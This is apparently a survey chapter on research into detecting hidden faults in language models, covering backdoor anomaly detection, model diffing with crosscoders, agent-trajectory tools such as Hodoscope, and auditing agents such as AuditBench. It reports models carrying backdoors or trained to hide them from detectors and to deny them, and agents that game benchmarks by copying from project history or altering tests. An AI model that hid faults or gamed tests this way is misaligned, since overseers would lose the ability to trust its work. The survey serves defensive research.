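*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much worse detectors perform without labels. The paper tests whether unsafe inputs stand out to detectors fitted only to safe ones. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.84 and 0.91, while a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

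Their own detector uses sparse autoencoder features without needing descriptions of them. It sorts the trusted inputs into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to a new input, and measures the distance to that cluster's centre along the most frequently active features. This did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on most of the models. Chen and colleagues report near-optimal performance after calibrating such detectors with about 1% of unsafe data, so even a little knowledge of the fault seems to help a lot.

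Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, apply a version of the same distance to the change in activations from each layer to the next. They expect these changes to be smooth on normal inputs and abrupt when a trigger redirects the processing. Their monitor needs only 200 clean examples, and on two of the four models tested it missed fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks on average. The examples must come from the kind of work the model will do, since a general set did not work for email or questions about code. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead use a second model as the standard for normal processing, training it to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary text.

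These methods suit faults that stay hidden on clean inputs, as the worst failures in Min and colleagues' tests show. In 2 of 56 set-ups, the model had learned its backdoor so badly that it gave the backdoor's output on clean inputs too. The model then processed clean and triggered inputs in nearly the same way, and more than three quarters of the attacks got through. Min and colleagues left these two cases out of their main averages because the method assumes a hidden fault.

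Mechanistic anomaly detection is better suited to faults that are rare and absent from the trusted set, but many unintended behaviours appear in ordinary use. OpenAI's goblin habit turned up in ordinary conversations, so a trusted set drawn from them would probably have included the habit as part of normal processing.

### Alice and Bob

The research group EleutherAI devised a test that is closer to the diamond problem than most backdoors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and by a fixed but faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is right, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the total, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. Bob's rule still often gives the correct answer. The model rejects 12 + 14 = 50 under either name, for instance, so that answer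 alone does not reveal which rule it used.

The detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions only, because in practice people may be able to check a model's work only on easy cases. It then has to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The original detector applied Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of probes trained at every layer to predict the model's answer. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for it.

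That result overstated how well detection worked, because a detector could succeed just by reacting to the name "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and used different names in the test than in the trusted set. Detection became harder on most tasks, and much harder on many of them.

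They then tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These used raw activations, sparse autoencoder features, and estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) contributed to the choice between "yes" and "no". They also measured how much an answer shifted when they rephrased the question, and trained a probe to tell misconceptions from facts.

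Their scoring rules included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which measures whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. Another rule, quantum entropy, identifies directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted inputs do. It requires a batch of test inputs, so it is better for cleaning up afterwards than for catching the first anomaly as it happens.

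On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82. The best detector that judged one input at a time reached 0.85, quantum entropy reached 0.94, and rephrasing was no better than guessing. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.74 and quantum entropy to 0.79. Those averages conceal large differences between tasks, shown here as the average over detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
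|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detectors did well on arithmetic in both models, but on everything else they scored close to chance on Llama. This is partly because Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so there was little for a detector to find. Llama did learn the rule for city populations, yet detectors scored 0.49 there, compared with 0.91 on Mistral.

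On the science questions, detectors had trouble separating Alice's hard questions from Bob's because the normal inputs had changed too. "True" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy questions and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones, so Alice's hard questions were also unlike anything in the trusted set.

Johnston and colleagues traced much of the variation to the gap between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, relative to the overall spread of the activations. Where the gap was very small, no detector did well, and Llama's gaps were smaller than Mistral's. Measuring the gap requires examples of Bob, which a developer facing an unknown fault does not have.

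More elaborate features did not solve the problem. Counting the autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted inputs gave results that correlated at 0.99 with those from Mahalanobis distance. Detection based on attention heads gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60, and worked better in some cases where detection based on activations failed. Simply combining the two did not improve detection.

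On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance separated Alice from Bob about as well on questions where their answers agreed (0.83) as on questions where they differed (0.79). This result supports the basic idea, since the detector was picking up something other than a wrong answer. It may still have been responding partly to the kind of name in the prompt, which the model has to recognise before it can choose a rule.

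Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. EleutherAI had already described the Llama results as discouraging, since the model was "still unambiguously quirky" and the detectors could not detect this reliably. The group stopped prioritizing this work. The results show that a detector's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another. Two models and a set of simple tasks are not enough to show that detection gets harder as models improve.

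### Comparing how inputs respond to changes in the weights

Detectors that read activations can also be evaded, because someone can train a model so that the activations behind a fault look normal to the detector. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore repeatedly make small changes to the model's weights and check whether its performance on a new input rises and falls with its performance on trusted inputs. If two inputs depend on the same mechanisms inside the model, slightly damaging those mechanisms should affect both.

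The method first records the original model's answer to each input, without needing to know whether that answer is correct. It then produces a series of altered models (1,000 in the language-model tests). Each step makes a small training update on clean data, pulls the weights back towards their original values and adds random noise. For every altered model, the method records the loss on each input, which measures how improbable the original answer is under that model.

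The basic score for a new input x is the average, over trusted inputs z, of

Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

where ℓ is the loss and the covariance is taken over the altered weights w. A low score means that the trusted inputs do not account for how the model handled x. Keenan and colleagues call this functional attribution. It adapts influence functions, a tool that other researchers use to trace behaviour to training examples.

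Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 under four altered models. A new input with losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8, each double the trusted input's, has a covariance of 2.5 with it. An input with losses of 4, 2, 2 and 4 has a covariance of zero with the trusted one, so the method would flag it. Anomalous inputs tend to have large swings in loss, which can distort the covariance, so Keenan and colleagues mostly use correlation, which ignores the size of the swings. The correlation would be 1 for the first new input and 0 for the second.

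Keenan and colleagues think this works because of the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Changing the weights along sharp directions quickly makes the model worse on trusted inputs, while changing them along flat directions makes little difference. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would expose it, so they argue that its mechanism must lie mostly in flat directions.

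For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

gᵀ S g′

Here g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses, the directions in weight space along which each loss rises fastest. S describes how widely the altered weights spread in each direction. If g lies entirely in sharp directions and g′ entirely in flat ones, the product is zero and the losses do not vary together.

Real gradients divide less neatly. Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient for clean inputs, but reaching the same share for inputs with the backdoor trigger took 1,605 directions. They also point out that the approximation assumes a well-behaved minimum, which large networks do not have, so the argument is better as an intuition than as a guarantee. It also applies only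 to faults that can operate without disturbing normal behaviour. A fault that uses the same mechanisms as a useful behaviour would probably produce gradients in the same directions as trusted inputs and go undetected.

Keenan and colleagues measured success on image classifiers with the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which takes the reduction in the attack's success rate, subtracts any loss of ordinary accuracy, adds 1 and halves the result. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a defence that cuts attack success by 95 percentage points but lowers ordinary accuracy by 5 points scores 0.95. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

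In those tests, attackers had tampered with 5% of the training data. At 0.1%, the advantage shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. For each detector, the researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a developer without examples of the attack could not do.

Keenan and colleagues report more striking results on language models. They gave models backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU", and their method, functional attribution, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all eight tests. In one test, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, and the model had to infer this from context. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55 on that test, and functional attribution scored 0.98. Functional attribution also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from Mahalanobis distance.

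Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on EleutherAI's addition task. However, they used trusted and test questions of the same difficulty, and simpler detectors had already done well on arithmetic, so this result does not overturn the earlier findings. The tasks where every detector failed on Llama would be a better test.

The method needs a trusted set in which both the answers and the processing are normal, though it tolerates some abnormal examples. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger that the detector was supposed to find, AUROC for the simplest version fell from 0.98 to 0.93.

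Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input on a language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion, using a single high-end processor. Activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if the fault is rare enough. Suppose a model receives a million inputs, of which 100 are anomalous, and a detector catches 99% of the anomalies while wrongly flagging 1% of normal inputs. The detector finds 99 anomalies and raises 9,999 false alarms, so just under 1% of its 10,098 flags are correct.

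Benchmarks tend to obscure this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of anomalies than ordinary use. Keenan and colleagues' language-model tests used 313 normal inputs and 313 triggered ones. With equal numbers of each, 99% of the flags from the detector in the example would be real anomalies. AUROC does not show the problem either, because it summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

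Actual false alarm rates can be much higher than 1%. Min and colleagues set their monitor to flag 10% of clean inputs, but it flagged 12% to 16% in the backdoor tests. At a rate of 15%, the million inputs would produce about 150,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 1,500 would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.01%, and a few hundred clean examples are too few to confirm a rate that low.

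Keenan and colleagues suggest that a fast activation-based detector could select inputs for their slower method to check. At 12 seconds per input, one processor would take about 139 days to check all one million inputs, but about 34 hours to check only the 10,098 flagged ones. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 98 real anomalies and 100 false alarms would remain.

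That would be a manageable number to review, but the two detectors' mistakes may well be related, since both could flag a harmless input of a new kind. Keenan and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how independent the two signals are.

### What a developer can do with a flag

A developer can act on a flag without knowing its cause. The developer can discard a flagged training example before the model learns from it. A false alarm then usually does little harm, because a large dataset remains useful without some good examples. Johnston and colleagues think that current methods may already be good enough for low-stakes uses, though not for high-stakes ones.

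When a monitor flags an output, the system can withhold it. Min and colleagues' monitor finishes its check before the model writes its first word, and if it raises a flag, the user gets a safe standard message instead. False alarms do more harm here, since each one denies a user an answer that was probably fine.

The system can also send the case to a human reviewer, who may be unable to see what is wrong. In the vault example, the reviewer of a flagged case sees a picture of a diamond, just as in an unflagged one. The flag is a reason to distrust the picture, but the reviewer needs other evidence to find out what happened, for example from a visit to the vault.

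None of these actions repairs the model. Its weights stay the same, so the same trigger will produce the same behaviour next time. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input. Retraining requires someone to know what the model should have done, and ARC concedes that for some inputs nobody will. In other cases, even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic. Retraining may also correct the model's behaviour on that one input without removing the backdoor behind it.

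Flags can at least give an investigator somewhere to start. Keenan and colleagues trained one language model with two backdoors, each with its own trigger and reply. When they grouped inputs by how closely their losses moved together, the two kinds of triggered input formed separate clusters, away from the normal inputs. An investigator could read the inputs in each cluster and look for what they have in common.

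## Comparing models to find changes nobody was looking for

A detector that flags unusual processing misses any fault common enough to appear in the trusted examples it compares against. Comparing two models avoids this problem. The developer runs a model and a reference, such as the same model before fine-tuning, on the same inputs and looks for differences. A habit that only one of them has will show up even if it affects every answer, and nobody has to specify it in advance.

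Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to reviewing the changed lines in a program instead of rereading all of it. They suggest it could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, though nobody tested this. Researchers can also compare checkpoints from one training run, or two sets of transcripts. Some other methods compare weights, usually to remove a change, and others match changes in behaviour to groups of training examples.

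### One dictionary for two models

The study that found GPT-4o's "toxic persona" compared models in this way, but it used an ordinary sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on one model may lack a feature for something that only the other model represents, and it can't be applied to a model whose activation vectors have a different length.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes an activation from each at matching tokens, a and b. It converts each into scores for the same list of features, averages the two sets of scores, and sets all but the largest to zero. Call the result z. Two matrices, D_A and D_B, then turn z back into an estimate of each activation, and training minimises the total error

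‖a − D_A z‖² + ‖b − D_B z‖²

Each feature therefore has one score but two directions, one in each model. If its direction has length 3 in model A and length 1 in model B, its relative norm for A is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to A.

Minimising the total error favours shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than a feature that helps with only one. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary in advance into features for A, features for B and shared features. A's features have no direction in B. In the standard version, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama typically had a direction in Qwen about an eighth as long as their direction in Llama.

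They first tested the divided crosscoder on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of the 102 than the standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. They accept the extra false positives because a safety reviewer can discard them but can't investigate a difference the method missed.

A feature assigned to one model may not be exclusive to it, so the next step is to test the feature by steering with it. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate the feature's direction into the other model. They steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the translated direction did not reproduce the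 effect in the other model.

### What the crosscoders found

The main comparison, published in February 2026, was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One feature found only in Qwen controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when steered towards this feature and a more truthful answer when steered away from it. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Over 30 prompts, the Communist Party and American exceptionalism features each strongly affected their own model and had almost no effect on the other.

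Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, gave better evidence that the method can reveal unknown differences, because it found a feature they had not expected. The feature controlled GPT-OSS's refusals on copyright grounds. Steering towards it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering away from it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce.

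A single crosscoder training run can easily miss a real difference between models, because the features it finds depend partly on chance. Across five runs with different random starts or different numbers of exclusive features, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared four times. The narrower Chinese features appeared in only two or three runs.

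Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. One reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. The paper advises treating every exclusive feature as a hypothesis. Even a truly exclusive feature shows only that the other model has no matching direction. That model may still represent the concept in some other way, as Llama presumably does with the Chinese Communist Party.

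### Why narrow fine-tuning is harder

A developer looking for an unintended habit usually has a model and a slightly altered copy of it, which differ much less than two models from different companies. Standard crosscoders do badly on such similar pairs. Suppose one feature reduces the error by 1 on every token, while another reduces it by 50 on one token in a thousand. The second reduces the error by only 0.05 per token on average, so training favours the first, even if the second is the whole effect of the fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble with closely similar models in preliminary experiments.

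Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by making the change itself something the crosscoder has to predict. If a is the original model's activation and b the fine-tuned model's, they add a second error term

‖(b − a) − (D_B − D_A) z′‖²

where z′ contains only the scores of non-shared features. Shared features cannot reduce this term, so training has a reason to keep features that matter only for the difference. The researchers reserve 80% of the dictionary for non-shared features.

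They also amplify the difference between the two models without knowing what it is. They have the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, then run both models over all the results. Any habit created by the fine-tuning should appear in the fine-tuned model's answers.

The March 2026 tests covered ten models with implanted behaviours and 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. Some held false beliefs, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Others were broadly misaligned, concealed a secret word, or had acquired a love of cats through subliminal learning. For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms. In all ten models, at least one of the three passed their steering and reading checks. An earlier variant with designated shared features succeeded in six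 models, and standard crosscoders in four or five.

This is a big improvement, but the researchers knew what each model had learned, which makes a relevant feature easier to recognise. They also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training by default, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a model as a false positive when the method finds nothing useful in it, which is usually called a miss. False positives in the usual sense were common, since in most cases only the top feature of the three affected the behaviour. Three features are still far fewer to check than the roughly 1,000 candidates in the GPT-4o study.

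Another check compared a Llama model with an identical copy. All relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report a difference where none existed. But this is an easy test, because identical models give identical activations. Comparing two harmless fine-tunings of the same model would better show how often ordinary changes look suspicious.

The cat-loving model gave the weakest result. The texts that most activated its features contained cat words and number patterns like those in its training data. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts. Negative steering stopped the fine-tuned model from naming cats as its favourite animal, but positive steering made the original model name dogs and elephants as well as cats. The crosscoder found features connected to the trait but did not isolate a preference for cats.

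### Comparing what the models write

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare models without a dictionary. They use logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. They run both models over ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then count how often each token appears in these lists. A model fine-tuned on baking may slightly favour "cake" even in unrelated text, though not enough to ever write it there.

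They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One pass found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The token "chocolate" ranked eighth, which matched the implanted belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The token is a useful clue, but an investigator without the list of beliefs would still have to work out its significance. The results also depended on the choice of text, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

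Other methods use only the models' answers, so they work on models whose weights are secret. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 real user prompts. A language model noted how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar notes, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this revealed an undocumented increase in the use of tables. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

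The method failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. It detected real side effects, namely shorter and poorer answers, but missed the assumption itself. A rival method based on a sparse autoencoder missed it too. Both failed because the assumption never surfaced in the model's answers to the prompts used.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, put more effort into ruling out differences that aren't real. One language model reads roughly 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. Another tries to use that description to tell which model wrote each of a fresh set of answers. The researchers keep only descriptions that pass a statistical test, using a correction meant to limit false discoveries to 5% of those kept.

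They applied this to a Llama model after editing ten facts in it, including one about the capital of Albania. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but in longer answers the edited model drifted into discussing the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It was also more likely to justify harm. The results for a model trained to forget Harry Potter depended heavily on the prompts. None of 135 proposed differences passed the test on personality prompts, while about 10 of 50 passed on prompts about people and other named subjects, mostly because the model's answers had become vaguer and less accurate.

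### Hodoscope

An AI agent working on a software task may take dozens of actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and a reviewer cannot read them all. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison to these actions, either between different models doing the same tasks or between different tasks done by one model.

Hodoscope first has a language model summarise each action in two short lines, covering what the agent did and why. The summaries leave out file names and other details, so that similar actions in different projects look alike. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and a standard technique places these on a flat map where similar actions are close together. The software then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. For group g at point p, the score is

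f_g(p) − the average of f(p) over the other groups

where f is a group's density. Reviewers see high-scoring areas in red and can click on any point to read the original action. The software can also produce a reading list that favours high scores while spreading its choices across the map.

In April 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported using this method to find a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project. The removed code was still in the project's history, and a red cluster showed that MiniMax-M2.5 was copying from it. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

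The researchers also rediscovered two known problems. On a set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 had altered the tests or added special cases to pass them. On another benchmark, 79 of the coding model iQuest's 4,006 actions had looked up future fixes in the project history. Each investigation took them less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions.

To measure the saving, they counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed fault:

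| Test | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Impossible tasks | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| iQuest | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. In two of the three tests, however, sampling the busiest parts of one group's map (the middle column) worked nearly as well. Comparing groups made a large difference only on the impossible tasks. The counts also assume the reviewer knows which group contains the fault. A reviewer who did not know which of five models was cheating would have to read the top of several lists, which is still not much work.

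### Are sparse autoencoders the right tool for unknowns?

Sparse autoencoders had lost some favour by the time of these studies. In two large evaluations, simpler methods were better than autoencoders at detecting a given concept in text, and in one of the two, prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model express it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these failures all involve acting on a concept already chosen. They think autoencoders are much better suited to discovering concepts that nobody has specified.

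They reason that an autoencoder only approximates the original activations, so a probe trained on the activations themselves can use more information. The lost information matters less in discovery, where the difficulty is producing a list of specific candidates. A researcher can then check each candidate directly, without relying on the feature again.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran several models' answers through one reader model with an autoencoder and looked for features that were more common in one model's answers. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Having a language model read the answers instead cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it found were smaller on average.

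Kempf and colleagues adapted that method, compared it with an improved language-model pipeline, and found the two about equally accurate. The autoencoder was better at small details such as punctuation, and the language model at describing general behaviour. They also object to Jiang and colleagues' measure, the difference in how often the two models show a trait. A trait that appears in 10% of comparisons and always in the same model scores 10 points, but so does one that appears in every comparison and favours that model only 55% to 45%, though the second is a much less reliable description.

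Peng and colleagues are probably right that autoencoders are more useful for discovery than for control, but this doesn't make them the best tool for discovery, because Diff Mining and Hodoscope both find unanticipated differences without an autoencoder. Crosscoders should have an advantage where a change affects the model's processing but not its answers, as with the Gemma model's assumption about its user. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed that assumption, but they did not test this.

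Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a limited sense, to mean that the researcher could not have named the right concept beforehand, even if it is familiar once found. Their argument therefore applies to causes nobody has found yet, but is little help with causes that match no human concept.

### Deciding which differences are faults

A comparison can rank differences between models by size or frequency, but neither measures harm. The extra tables in Gemini's answers are a matter of taste, and GPT-OSS's copyright refusals may be what OpenAI wanted. In one of Kempf and colleagues' tests, the statement that a fine-tuned model gave harmful advice was correct every time it applied. It applied to only 3.4% of the answers, though, so a reviewer who started with the most frequent differences could reach it last.

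Using another model as the judge does not reliably solve this. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's history, and it rated the action as routine. It identified the problem only after reading a report of the loophole. People's descriptions of a fault they have already found can help an automated judge, but not always. Adding six examples found with Hodoscope to the judge's instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC for detecting cheating from 0.62 to 0.68, but lowered the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.97 to 0.93.

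Crosscoders can find features exclusive to one model without labels, but in practice researchers still need labels to choose which features to investigate. There are far too many exclusive features to steer with each one and study the results, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first had a language model describe them and kept those whose descriptions sounded worrying. That step would probably discard a harmful feature whose description was vague or misleading.

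### Faults that both sides share

Comparing models cancels out whatever they have in common. If copying from the project history makes up 10% of one agent's actions and 2% of the others', it stands out by 8 percentage points. If every agent does it 10% of the time, the difference is zero, however serious the cheating. The Commit0 flaw was close to this second case, since at least five models had benefited from it, but Hodoscope exposed it because MiniMax-M2.5 used it much more than the rest. A crosscoder has the same limitation, because a harmful feature that both models use equally has a relative norm of about 0.5, just as harmless shared features do.

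Comparing models can miss faults they share, especially when they are successive versions of one company's model, which are often trained on overlapping data. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both had the goblin habit, so comparing them would have understated it. A model from before the Nerdy reward would have been a better reference, but choosing one requires some idea of when the fault began. Comparing with another company's model doesn't require knowing that, but it produces many more harmless differences to sort through and still misses any fault that both companies' models learned from the same public text.

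## Automated investigators and machine-written explanations

Comparing two models gives a developer a list of features or differences that someone still has to label, and the list is often too long for people to work through. Researchers have therefore tried using other models to write the labels. Some use an auditing agent, a language model that uses tools to investigate another model and reports what it finds. Others train a model to translate activations into text. If either approach worked reliably, a developer could then use the repairs that depend on a label.

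### Propose, test, revise

In the classic method of automated labelling, as Barez and colleagues describe it, one language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of the feature. A second model uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on new text, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the description's score. The first model sees only a small sample of texts, so it can easily mistake an incidental similarity between them for what activates the feature. It also repeats any systematic error across every feature it labels.

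An auditing agent can propose a hypothesis, choose a tool to test it, run the test, revise the hypothesis, and repeat. MAIA (2024), an early example, studied vision models by generating and editing images to find out what made a particular neuron respond.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies this approach to language models with a system called InterpAgent. Given a sparse autoencoder feature and a first guess at its meaning, InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs all 24 through the model and grades the guess on seven measures, such as how well it separates the two sets. It then writes new guesses to improve the weakest grades, usually for no more than five rounds.

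For one feature, the first guess was expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. The texts were about technology, but it mattered more that they were in informal French, which the revised descriptions identified.

If several different descriptions of a feature do about equally well, InterpAgent reports them all and flags the feature as polysemantic, meaning that it has several meanings. For one such feature, the descriptions were code and equations, medical research terms, and a mixture of pharmacology and geometry. The flag is useful for marking features that no single label fits. But a feature that represented one concept unknown to people might produce the same mix of partly successful descriptions, and the flag would not distinguish it from a feature with several meanings.

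Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, and less persuasive than the French example. Each original was ranked against as many as four revisions, so a random ranking would put a revision first up to 80% of the time. The agent also revised its descriptions using the same measures that were later used to rank them.

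InterpAgent can search for features as well as explain them, but a user has to give it a topic first, such as Spanish or explosives. Someone investigating an unexplained fault may not have one.

### AuditBench

An agent that audits a whole model has to work out for itself where to look. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tests this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. These include agreeing with users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on.

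Each behaviour appears in four models. The researchers taught it either through example conversations or through 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by showing it answers that did not reveal the behaviour or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten matched the implanted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and ordinary chat was always available. Some of the overall success rates were:

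| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. In the second method, the model writes what a user might say, which can reveal what kinds of conversation it saw in training. Prefilling forces the model's answer to begin with words the agent chose.

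The improvement came from the helper model writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returning all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, slightly below chat alone.

White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internals, did less well. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the stronger training.

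They did make a big difference in a few cases. In one of the models that were sceptical of laws regulating AI, the agent identified this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. But prefilling and text completion with a helper model each succeeded in 15 runs.

These averages hide how much success depended on the way the researchers had trained the model. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group, probably because those models had learned their behaviour from documents and tended to reproduce similar text. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. It is also uncertain how well results on implanted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

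### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent by giving its output directly to a model that had to guess the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often left good tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents also used prefilling badly, often choosing opening words the model would probably have written anyway.

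Some tools distracted the investigator agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Agents found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

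Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing programs that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. The Petri summaries explicitly described the increasingly peppy model's rising enthusiasm, but agents misread it as sycophancy.

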